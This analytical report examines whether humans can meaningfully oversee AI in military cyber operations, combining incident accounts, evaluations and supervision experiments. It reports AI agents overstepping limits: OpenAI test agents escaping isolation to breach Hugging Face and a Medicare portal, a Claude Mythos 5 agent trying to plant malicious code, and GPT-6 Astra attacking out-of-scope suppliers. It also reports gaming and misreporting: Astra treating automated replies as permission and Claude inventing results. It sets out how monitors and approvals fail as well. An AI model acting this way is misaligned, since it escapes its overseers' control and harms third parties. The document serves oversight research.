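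The order of events in these sequences matters more than how many minutes they take. In the first, the AI checks that its attack will work before a person approves the break-in. In the second, it creates a lasting way back into the system and downloads the results before anyone reviews them and approves the final selection of data. A person who refuses at that point can stop the data from going further, but the AI has already copied it. Anthropic's account is inconsistent about movement inside the network, the stage with the most decisions. In the overview, people authorise the use of stolen passwords at this stage, but in the detailed description they only review the passwords and authorise access to particularly sensitive systems.

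The operators had a practical reason to stay involved. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so somebody had to check its claims. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This reason for keeping people in the loop will weaken as models become more reliable, regardless of what governments have declared.

Anthropic could see only how the group used Claude, so its estimate of the human share may miss work done elsewhere. Its report contains no technical evidence that would let outsiders check the attribution to China. The campaign collected intelligence and did not try to disable anything, and its operators might have reviewed a destructive step more carefully. Still, like the colonel's government, a state behind such a campaign could truthfully say that humans had been involved.

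### Tests of attack and defence

Tests show how far AI models can get in a cyberattack when no human approves their actions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from the first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It did so in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Stronger models have been released since these tests.

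The simulation shows that an attack can run from beginning to end without a human decision after the start. It does not show that an AI could take over a well-guarded military headquarters unnoticed, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The same model, given the same task, sometimes took over the network and sometimes stopped partway, so a commander who approved such an operation could not have predicted how far it would go.

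For defence, the best public test is the AI Cyber Challenge, a DARPA contest that ended in August 2025. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws the organisers had planted in widely used open-source software, with no human help during the scored round. Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also discovered 18 real flaws. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair.

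These systems corrected program code on the organisers' machines. They did not have to expel an intruder from a working network, where a repair can stop a service people depend on. The software's maintainers still had to decide what to do about the real flaws.

Whether there is time for that decision depends on how fast attackers move. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker that measures the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first observed use in an attack. That average fell below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The article argues that if an attacker's AI needs only minutes, a defender who waits for a person to review each repair may lose. An average over many flaws is weak evidence about any one military network, and the article limits its argument by distinguishing reversible actions from irreversible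 ones, and automatic repair of an isolated system from automatic selection of targets for lethal strikes.

### OpenAI's agents and the people watching them

The 2026 incidents with OpenAI's agents show that oversight can fail even when people have both the authority and the means to stop a system. The incidents happened during the company's own civilian tests, and nobody had ordered an attack on the organisations that the agents entered.

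In July, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and use security flaws. It had reduced their safeguards for the tests and tried to isolate them from the internet, but they got out. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently because they expected to find material there that would help them solve the test problems. OpenAI wrote in its August 2026 technical report that the models went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

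Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI began an investigation on 19 July after an alert about other suspicious activity inside the company. On 20 July, a week after the intrusion had ended, it concluded that its own agents had probably been responsible.

OpenAI's staff had weeks of warnings before the intrusion, which left them only thirteen hours to notice and stop it. On about 26 May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages through a shared software server and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a security evaluation, but those on call advised there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the server. They took it offline and blocked the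 routes they knew about. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents found another way out within about two days.

These people were on the loop, and for most of that period they had enough time to respond but did not understand what the activity meant. OpenAI acknowledges that the significance of the agents' messages was not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

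Stopping the agents also took time once OpenAI knew. It began containing them on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models. It then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

The account of the early warnings comes largely from OpenAI itself. The company asked two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only for the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their review therefore did not cover the 27 June decision not to stop the test.

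### The Medicare delay

OpenAI took much longer to discover an intrusion in Australia. In June, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research public spending on medicine was repeatedly blocked when it tried to get data. It found a way into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and read public and non-public files. Nobody was testing its ability to attack computers. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* cites a BBC report that this was probably the first known breach of a government system by rogue AI agents.

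The agent did little damage, and OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had read patient records. The timeline is more worrying. TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable* (2026) gives the dates of the intrusion and its discovery, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what happened next, using emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

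| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| OpenAI discovers its agents' role | 20 July | 11 August |
| OpenAI informs the affected organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| Time from intrusion to discovery | 7 days after it ended | 54 days |

OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion only when it searched back through the records of what Information Age describes as billions of agent runs. It then waited 30 days before telling the Australian agency that runs the portal. Its email went to a public address that staff checked once a day, and they read it almost 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on 15 September, nearly three months after the intrusion. The prime minister's office learned of it four days later.

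Delays like these would limit the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September. A government can use such a channel only after it learns that its software did something wrong. In the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed the breach before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. If the agents had entered a foreign military network instead, the other government might have spent that week treating the intrusion as deliberate. Armed forces may well monitor their operations more closely than OpenAI monitored its tests, but there is no public evidence to support a comparison.

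### Agents that exceeded their assigned scope

AISI had a similar incident in its own tests in July 2026. It had given models open internet access and switched off the safeguards that their makers use to block attacks. In 10 of 122 runs, the models took 19 unauthorised actions on the real internet, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). One agent took most of these actions. In the worst case, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a software project unrelated to the test. AISI (2026) later wrote that the incident was serious but caused no real-world harm.

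An ordinary human review stopped the agent. A bystander read the proposed code and warned that it was malicious, and the project's maintainer rejected it. The maintainer was in the loop in the strict sense, because the code could not enter the project without the maintainer's approval. Unlike OpenAI's staff, the reviewers could see the code itself and had enough time to read it.

Cases like this led AISI to test systematically whether models stay within their assigned task. It published the results in September, and *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes them. The researchers gave OpenAI's models difficult security problems and recorded whether the models attacked software suppliers that were not part of the task. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to Help Net Security's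 *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 never did.

The researchers then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra attacked less often but did not stop entirely. Pre-authorised limits have the same weakness when they are written as instructions. If the colonel's order confines the software to the air-defence servers, a model can read the order, refer to it in its reasoning and still go beyond it. A technical barrier that blocks connections to any other machine would be more reliable, but OpenAI's agents got past barriers too, and the colonel cannot build one inside an enemy's network.

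Astra often sent requests for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A request for permission is a safeguard only if a person answers it and the software cannot proceed without the answer. Neither was true in this test, so the model appeared to consult a human when none was in the loop.

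These percentages do not predict how often Astra would do this in real use. Other AI models simulated every tool and network in the test, and AISI had disabled the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its released products. Astra may also have recognised the simulation and behaved differently as a result. Souly and colleagues think this may explain some of the attacks but do not think it removes the concern.

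### What the US Army allows its agents to do

The US Army gives the most detailed recent public account of how a military cyber force supervises AI agents. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, head of Army Cyber Command, told a Washington conference on 12 October 2026 that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop", as Ceder reported in *Military Times*. His command uses AI to run, defend and attack networks. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reported that the effort began in April under Task Force Lexington, with agents for a handful of jobs, such as data engineer and exploitation analyst.

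An agent gains independence one task at a time. The Army trains each agent for a job that a human also does, and the agent must qualify before it receives a mission. Personnel then watch it work, correct its mistakes and retrain it if necessary. A governance board inside the command decides whether the agent may do a particular task without human intervention, a choice Eubank described as letting the agent do something on its own or having a human check it. The command makes such judgements daily and weekly and intends to loosen the restrictions gradually.

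This is more useful than a general promise of human involvement, because somebody has to decide what a human must do for each task. But "human-in-the-loop" means something looser here than approving each action. TechRadar's *US Army’s AI agents are learning real cyber jobs* reported that personnel review an agent's output before giving it its next assignment. Ceder reported that every team of agents checks in with its human team daily. A person is therefore in the loop between assignments, but people may only be watching while an agent works on one. The daily check comes after many of the actions it covers.

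Agents can produce a large amount of work for people to check. Eubank said an agent could finish in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months, so one daily check may cover about three months of a person's work. According to SC Media's *Army establishes new task force to explore AI in cyber command*, 17 groups of agents already scan the military network every day, while the task force has only eight to ten people. Other personnel share the supervision, but neither figure shows how closely anyone reads the results.

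So far the command reserves decisions about risk for people. Eubank said in August that it had "not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf". In October he said that no agent had strayed and credited tight restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. He may be right, but he is describing his own programme, and no outside body has published a check of it. After the Medicare case, the lack of a known incident is weaker evidence that no agent has strayed than it would have been before. AISI's results may not apply to the Army's agents, since SC Media reported that the task force had deliberately avoided the most advanced commercial models.

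The Army is moving from AI tools that advise soldiers to tools that act. In August 2025, FedTech's *TechNet Augusta* (2025) described GHOSTCREW, an AI tool that predicted routes of attack and recommended responses for soldiers who test the Army's own defences. The soldiers made the final decision. By June 2026, AI was finding threats in network data so that soldiers could concentrate on assessing them and choosing a response, according to the command's own account, *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026). A newer programme, Project Griffin, would have agents respond to threats themselves, so that a person would not need to get to a keyboard immediately.

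The reason is the one Moore and colleagues gave in 2003. In April 2026 the Army invited technology executives to an exercise about AI-driven attacks that adapted faster than human defenders could respond, according to EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. The Army has not yet decided which responses Griffin's agents may carry out, and it plans to begin with its own part of the network. In public remarks, Eubank has not explained what evidence the governance board needs before it releases a task, or whether the board sets a higher standard for agents that attack other people's networks.

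## How much human review fits in the time available

The Army's governance board decides task by task whether a person has to check an agent's work. People can approve every action in an operation only if they can review each one before it takes effect and can keep up with the number of actions. Some tasks don't meet these conditions, which leaves the board little choice about whether to require that approval. Both conditions can be tested with simple arithmetic.

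### The two timing conditions

The first condition compares two lengths of time. Let *r* be the review time, from noticing an action to sending the decision. Let *w* be the time to irreversible effect, counted from the moment the reviewer can see the proposed action. A person can approve the action in time only if

*r* < *w*

Either the defenders or the intruder can set *w*. If the colonel's software holds an action until an answer arrives, *w* lasts as long as the opportunity to act. If an intruder is already wiping the colonel's files, the intruder causes the irreversible effect, and *w* runs out whether or not the defenders are ready. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a conceptual paper on automating software security, uses the ratio between *w* and *r* as one of five criteria for deciding how much a machine may do alone. Ghanem argues that when *w* is shorter than *r*, people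 can either let the machine act within limits or not automate the task.

The second condition concerns the workload. Let *a* be the number of actions per second that need approval, and *n* the number of reviewers. Each reviewer finishes one action every *r* seconds, so the team keeps up only if

*a* × *r* ≤ *n*

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, describe what happens to companies that break this condition when AI agents write their software. People still approve changes, but they rely on automated checks instead of reading the code. Romanchuk and Bondar call this "ritual review" and note that it leaves the same records as review by someone who understood each change. They also argue that adding more automated checks makes the problem worse, because a list of passed checks is quicker to read than the code. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure the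 point at which review breaks down.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load per reviewer, beyond which the system must slow down, pause its less important agents or get more reviewers. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) instead describes software that tolerates more errors when experts are busy, so that it sends them fewer cases. In a military operation, this second method would reduce human control at the busiest moments, perhaps without any commander having decided to reduce it.

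Meeting both conditions still does not guarantee a useful review. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* cites a 2025 ProPublica report that Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems. To comply with Pentagon restrictions, Microsoft hired Americans to enter the engineers' changes. These "digital escorts" often did not understand the changes, so more time would not have helped them much.

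### A worked example

Suppose the colonel's software takes two actions a second for ten hours, and a person needs 60 seconds to review each one. These figures are assumptions, but Anthropic reported a peak of several operations a second in the GTG-1002 campaign.

| Quantity | Arithmetic on the assumed figures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in the whole operation | 2 × 36,000 seconds | 72,000 |
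| Reviewers needed to approve every action | 2 × 60 seconds | 120 |
| Share of actions covered by five approvals | 5 ÷ 72,000 | About 0.007% |
| Further actions before a stop order takes effect, if it needs five minutes | 2 × 300 seconds | 600 |

The 120 reviewers are a bare minimum. They can keep up only if the actions arrive evenly and nobody takes a break, and a burst of activity would create a backlog that they could never clear. They also need 120 actions to review at once, which is possible only if the software is following many routes through the network in parallel. If each step depends on the result of the one before, only one reviewer can work at a time, and approving the 72,000 actions would take 50 days of continuous review.

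Human control may be stronger than the 0.007 per cent suggests, because the five approvals could cover the most important decisions, such as the choice of target and the final shutdown. But a government that relied on those approvals could not say that a person had approved every decision the AI made, as the phrase "any military decision" requires.

The stop order matters when a human is on the loop. Five minutes is optimistic if it includes the time to notice that something is wrong. OpenAI, for example, discovered its agents' part in the Hugging Face intrusion a week after the intrusion had ended. If the software is in a closed network, the order may never reach it.

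These results depend heavily on the assumptions. At one action a minute, a single reviewer could just keep up. At two actions a second and five seconds of review each, ten reviewers would be enough, but they could probably learn little about an unfamiliar computer in that time.

Moore and colleagues found that the number of machines infected by the Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds, which is about seven doublings during a one-minute review. If a reviewer had received a request to stop the worm when it had infected one machine, it would have infected about 130 by the time the reviewer answered. The calculation does not extend to a five-minute stop order, because Slammer's growth slowed as its own traffic clogged the networks.

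### Where approval fits

The two conditions give different answers at different stages of an operation.

| Stage | Is there time to review an action? | Can reviewers keep up? | What a person can realistically approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Usually | Yes for targets, no for individual scans | The target and the extent of the search |
| Access | Usually, unless somebody is about to fix the flaw | Yes for the way in, no for each attempt | The way in |
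| Movement | Until a defender reacts | Rarely | Exceptional steps |
| Effect | Yes, if planned in advance | Yes for one release, no for every step it sets off | The release |
| Withdrawal | Usually, unless code is still spreading | Often | Leaving a way back in |
| Defence of one's own network | Often not | Not during a large attack | Counterstrikes and lasting changes |

Human approval fits best when the target is chosen and when a planned effect is released. If planners have spent weeks preparing to shut down an enemy's air-defence servers before an air raid, a colonel can easily spend half an hour on the final decision. Approving much earlier would allow more time for thought, but the information would be older when the software acted. For example, someone might have moved an airport's systems onto one of the servers after the approval.

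Movement inside the network usually breaks the workload condition first. The colonel could ask to approve only exceptional steps, such as entering a computer that the software cannot identify. If one action in a thousand were exceptional, the example would produce 72 requests in ten hours, or about one every eight minutes, and one person could review them. This may also be safer than asking about everything. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), which models a reviewer who tires but does not test real people, finds that sending more actions for approval can let more harmful ones through. Reviewing only exceptional steps requires software that can recognise them.

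Suppose next that an enemy administrator notices the intrusion and starts to disconnect machines. The software may have seconds to hide, leave or trigger the shutdown early. The operation could fail during a one-minute review, but the delay would not otherwise harm the colonel's side. When a government says there was no time for human review, it may mean only that it was unwilling to lose the opportunity.

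For a defender under attack, however, waiting lets the intruder do damage. Ghanem would therefore let a machine block the source of an attack by itself if the block expires automatically, and isolate a working computer by itself if people have tested automatic restoration. A person would have to explicitly authorise each live target before the machine scanned or exploited it. Ghanem wrote these rules for testing and protecting software, and nobody has tested them in war, but they suggest a sensible limit on automation in military cyber defence. Software could block an intrusion at machine speed while a person decided whether to strike back at its apparent source.

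### Pre-authorised limits

When nobody can approve each action, a person can still approve limits in advance. The most useful guide to what those limits should cover comes from the debate on physical weapons. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, notes that an autonomous weapon is triggered by its surroundings, so its user does not know exactly what it will attack, when or where. The study recommends combining limits on the weapon's use with control of its surroundings and human supervision.

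For the colonel's software, the limits on use could look like this:

- **Targets.** A list of particular servers, with features that the software can check. "Air-defence systems" would leave too much to its judgement.
- **Actions.** It may copy passwords and stop listed services. It may not delete data or switch off programs that it cannot identify.
- **Reach.** It may pass only through certain parts of the network, and must leave any machine that appears to be medical.
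- **Duration.** It stops at dawn by its own clock, because an order to stop may not reach it.
- **Effects.** It may disable no more than the listed number of servers, and only in a way that technicians can reverse.
- **Response at a limit.** It stops and does not look for another way to finish the task.

Control of the surroundings is much harder in cyber operations. A navy can choose an empty stretch of sea, but the colonel cannot remove the hospital from the enemy's network. Supervision is also weak if the link is unreliable. Human control in an enemy network therefore depends almost entirely on the limits, whereas defenders can also rearrange their own network and watch what happens in it.

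Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion, because a mistake that people can undo is only a setback. Ghanem cites a 2025 trial in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database after people had told it to make no changes. The company recovered the data from a backup.

Reversibility is harder to guarantee in someone else's network. The colonel can restart the servers only if the software still has access to them, and restarting them would not undo an air raid that succeeded because they were off. No one can undo the copying of a secret file either, even though it damages nothing.

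Limits can also fail when the network differs from the plan. Suppose one of the listed servers has started handling air traffic control since the planners last looked. The software would attack a permitted target with a permitted action at a permitted time, so no limit would stop it. In an opinion article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli describes a related problem in which every step looks harmless but the sequence is harmful. Checking each step would miss this, so the limits also have to cover the total effect.

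The system may also exceed its limits, as AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra showed. Oktenli argues that a separate mechanism should enforce permission outside the AI model, where nobody can talk the model into an exception. Before a high-stakes action, the system would wait a fixed period for authorisation and abort if none came. This is practical in the colonel's own network, but in an enemy network the colonel would have to pass every command through a checking program at headquarters, which requires a working link. An enemy could stop the operation by cutting that link, and a commander may not want to accept that risk. Stopping halfway can also do harm if the software has already switched off something that people need.

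### Control or delegation

Supporters of pre-authorised limits say that a person who sets them carefully exercises more control than one who approves a request every few seconds. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) makes this case by analogy with advance care directives, which tell doctors what to do when patients can no longer decide for themselves. It proposes an "advance control directive" for autonomous systems that act too fast, or too slowly, for a person to follow. Commanders would study the system beforehand in exercises and simulations. Simulations of fast cyber countermeasures would run slowly enough for commanders to work through each decision.

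Writing a directive in advance would probably produce better judgements than a rushed approval. But the medical analogy only partly holds, because patients accept risks to themselves and doctors can interpret their wishes when something unexpected happens. The colonel accepts risks on behalf of hospital patients in another country, while an enemy tries to create situations that the directive does not cover. Devitt offers a method for writing such directives but does not specify what limits they should contain.

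In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use the same phrase for a looser arrangement based on mission command, the military practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaving them to decide how. A machine would act within the "commander's intent" in the same way. They argue that this suits battles in which the link to a machine may fail, and that controlling the machine directly would waste its speed advantage.

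Hepworth and colleagues' own fictional example shows the difficulty. A commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital in a self-driving vehicle and orders it to report back, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's request for guidance does not get through, so it takes the detour without approval. The commander learns of this partway through and approves it. Hepworth and colleagues present the vehicle's behaviour as the initiative expected of a good human subordinate.

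The decision may have been right for the soldier, but the 5 per cent limit stopped applying as soon as the link failed. In a closed network there may be no link for the whole operation. If the colonel's software treated limits this way, it could enter the hospital's computer because the permitted route had closed and the colonel wanted the servers off before the raid. A human subordinate who did this would understand what a hospital is and might face a court martial. Hepworth and colleagues accept that the mutual trust that mission command relies on does not apply to machines.

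Critics argue that setting limits in advance still delegates the decision to the machine. Article 36 argued in 2013 that setting some parameters of a mission is not enough, and The Cipher Brief objects to calling people "in the loop" when they cannot verify what the machine decides. It gives governments two honest options. They can slow or narrow the system until review is possible, or they can admit that the decision is autonomous and design the controls and accountability to match. In the second case, more of the responsibility would fall on those who built, tested and authorised the system.

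Commanders who pre-authorise limits are delegating, as commanders always have. They keep control if they can describe the worst outcome the limits permit and have good reason to accept it. A short list of servers, a working expiry time and a rule to stop at any limit could pass this test in a network the planners knew well, but an order to "disable enemy air defences by dawn" could not. Neither arrangement is "human in the loop" in the sense that a person approves each action, even if a government calls it that.

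### Minimum decision times

Another way to protect human judgement is to require a minimum delay before a machine acts. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not cover defensive systems that must react immediately.

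Jacqueline Viteznik explains the five-second figure in ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*. Studies of drivers taking over from automated cars suggest that people understand very little of a situation in under three seconds, and that more time helps most up to about seven seconds. Viteznik takes an upper bound from combat research, in which delays of about ten seconds in updating positions made it harder for soldiers to tell friend from enemy. That research measured the harm from old information, so it is weak evidence of how long a person should think. Viteznik also cites a Patriot missile battery that shot down a friendly Tornado aircraft during the Iraq war. Its operator had less than ten seconds but may well have had more than five, and Viteznik concedes that a five-second rule would not have solved the problem by itself.

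The proposal concerns lethal force and does not mention cyber operations. A driver can see the road, but someone reviewing an intrusion may need to find out what a server does and who depends on it, which is likely to take minutes or hours. A minimum time also helps only with the first timing condition. If software proposes 100 actions at once, the same five seconds cover all of them, and one reviewer may have looked at only one. To protect judgement, a rule would also have to limit the number of actions per reviewer and require the reviewer's explicit approval before the software proceeds.

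Stock exchanges use a different method. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law notes that, after the "flash crash" of 2010, American markets introduced circuit breakers that halt trading in a share when its price moves too violently. It suggests similar safeguards that would restrict military AI when a conflict intensified beyond a set threshold, giving leaders time to assess the situation. The colonel's software could pause automatically if it entered more than 20 machines in a minute or lost contact with headquarters, so people could save their attention for unusual moments. But the pause would stop only the colonel's side, whereas an exchange can halt trading for everyone.

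### A score for human control

Some researchers have tried to measure human control instead of arguing about the term. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, calls "meaningful human control" useless, and potentially harmful, unless somebody defines it further, and proposes a test with three factors: time, geography and discernment. Nayak and colleagues go further with the score on which their proposed treaty wording relies. They rate a system from 0 to 1 on each of five dimensions and add the ratings with weights:

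Score = 0.25 *U* + 0.25 *P* + 0.30 *O* + 0.10 *T* + 0.10 *A*

The letters stand for understanding, prediction, override, time and audit. *T* is 0 if an action becomes irreversible as soon as anyone can observe it, and 1 if people have hours or more. The weights are illustrative. Nayak and colleagues found no published study that asked experts how to weigh the five dimensions against one another.

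A system has to exceed a threshold that rises with the probability, π, that its target is civilian:

Threshold = 0.70 π + 0.30 (1 − 1/*R*)

*R* is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. Nayak and colleagues set it at 15 and note that no court has adopted that number. If there is an 85 per cent chance that the target is civilian, the threshold is 0.875.

A system with perfect ratings for everything except time, where it gets 0, scores 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.30 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.90 and passes. It would keep passing until the target was about 89 per cent likely to be civilian. It gets full marks for a stop button that always works, even though nobody could press it before the damage was done.

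Nayak and colleagues recognise that a system can pass on its total despite a low rating on one dimension. They give the example of a system that passes with only 0.60 for override, and say that assessors must also check each dimension separately. In the 85 per cent case this check would require at least 0.85 for time, so the system with a zero would fail. Their proposed treaty wording, however, mentions only the total. It would be simpler to use the lowest of the five ratings as the score, because then a high rating for auditing could not offset a zero for time.

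The ratings are also uncertain. Nayak and colleagues give NotPetya 0.29 for override, although they say it had no built-in way to abort and their scale gives 0 in that case. In their assessment, eleven real operations score between 0.19 and 0.66. The only system to pass is a hypothetical defensive one, which they rate at 0.91. When they had three copies of an AI model rate it independently, the copies gave it 0.80 to 0.82, below the threshold.

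The score also omits the workload condition. A system that gives people an hour to review each action gets the highest score for time, even if it proposes 7,200 actions in that hour and has one reviewer.

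## What experiments on human supervisors show

A reviewer who has an hour for each action can still approve the wrong one. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied this by giving people machine advice that is sometimes wrong, along with information they know is reliable to check it against. In newer experiments, people supervise AI agents, and researchers plant harmful actions among the useful ones. Across these experiments, most participants could have checked and refused, but they let many of the errors through.

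### The first experiments on automation bias

In a study published in 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students operate a simple flight simulator. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) treated the results as a warning about cockpit design, and Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. The students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button when either showed an event that needed a response. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended responses. Skitka told these students that the aid sometimes failed but that the gauges and map were always right.

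The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, even though they put its reliability at about 81 per cent, below the true figure of 94 per cent. Those who felt that the aid took responsibility off them missed more events and followed more wrong recommendations.

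The colonel could make both errors too. If the software does not flag that a server also supports a hospital, the colonel may not ask. If it labels a server as military but a network map shows otherwise, the colonel may approve the shutdown without looking at the map.

### Experience with AI and military training

Experience with AI reduces this reliance, but perhaps not at first. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. They then got a recommendation from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

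Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. These figures measure reliance rather than error, since changing an answer is not always a mistake. They suggest that a brief introduction to AI could make an officer more deferential, although people who know a lot about AI probably differ from others in many ways.

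Skill at the task also mattered. People who had identified every aircraft correctly in practice switched their answers 18 per cent of the time after AI advice, against more than 25 per cent for those who had identified none. Even an experienced officer reviewing an intrusion into an unfamiliar network may be closer to the second group, because the officer has so little to compare the software's advice with.

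In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers about half as often. They were also more likely to switch when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of cases) than when testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). The civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both conditions (11.7 and 11.4 per cent).

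Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at identifying aircraft, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right against 52 per cent for the civilians, so they needed advice less. The civilians had taken the test three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools.

### Alerts in security operations centres

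In cyber defence, analysts in security operations centres do this kind of checking every day when they decide which automatic alerts to investigate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of research, describes how they cope with a constant stream of uninformative alerts. They suppress some with blanket rules, skim the rest by severity, and rely too much on the severity scores their tools assign, so a skilled intruder can hide in activity they no longer check.

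Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for the share of false alarms across the field. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a paper on an AI assistant for these centres, cites a 2022 study by Bushra Alahmadi and colleagues whose title begins "99% false positives". That study was a qualitative one of analysts' views, so the number is not a measured average. If it were right for a centre that receives 1,000 alerts a day, only ten would be real, and an analyst who dismissed every alert unread would be right 990 times. The analyst would learn from daily experience not to look, and nothing would correct that habit until an attack got through.

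### People who approve an AI agent's actions

People who supervise AI agents have a similar experience, but they get into the habit of saying yes. Most organisations still let their agents do little between checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68 per cent of which took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The colonel's software takes two actions a second, so it would reach ten steps in five seconds.

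The largest experiment on such approvals was run by Anthropic, which sells the coding agent used in it. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers used the agent, which asked for permission before it ran a command. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* had only modelled this kind of fatigue.

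Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most human approvals with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a bad command could not ruin their own projects. Still, Anthropic's paying customers approve 97 per cent of such requests in real use. Most of the requests are probably harmless, and a high approval rate alone does not show that people have stopped reading them.

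In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three ways to supervise an agent. The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, each supervised the same simulated day, in which an AI assistant took 18 actions involving email, travel and money. Eleven actions served the user's instructions, and seven went beyond them, for example by reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

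One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the person. A third group set four rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | AI model checks first | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
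| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unauthorised actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

Participants who had to approve every action blocked the most unauthorised actions, but still let two in five go ahead. They spent about eight seconds on each decision. The participants in the study were not experts and had nothing at stake, so a military reviewer might well do better. All three groups reported a high sense of control, including the one that blocked the fewest unauthorised actions.

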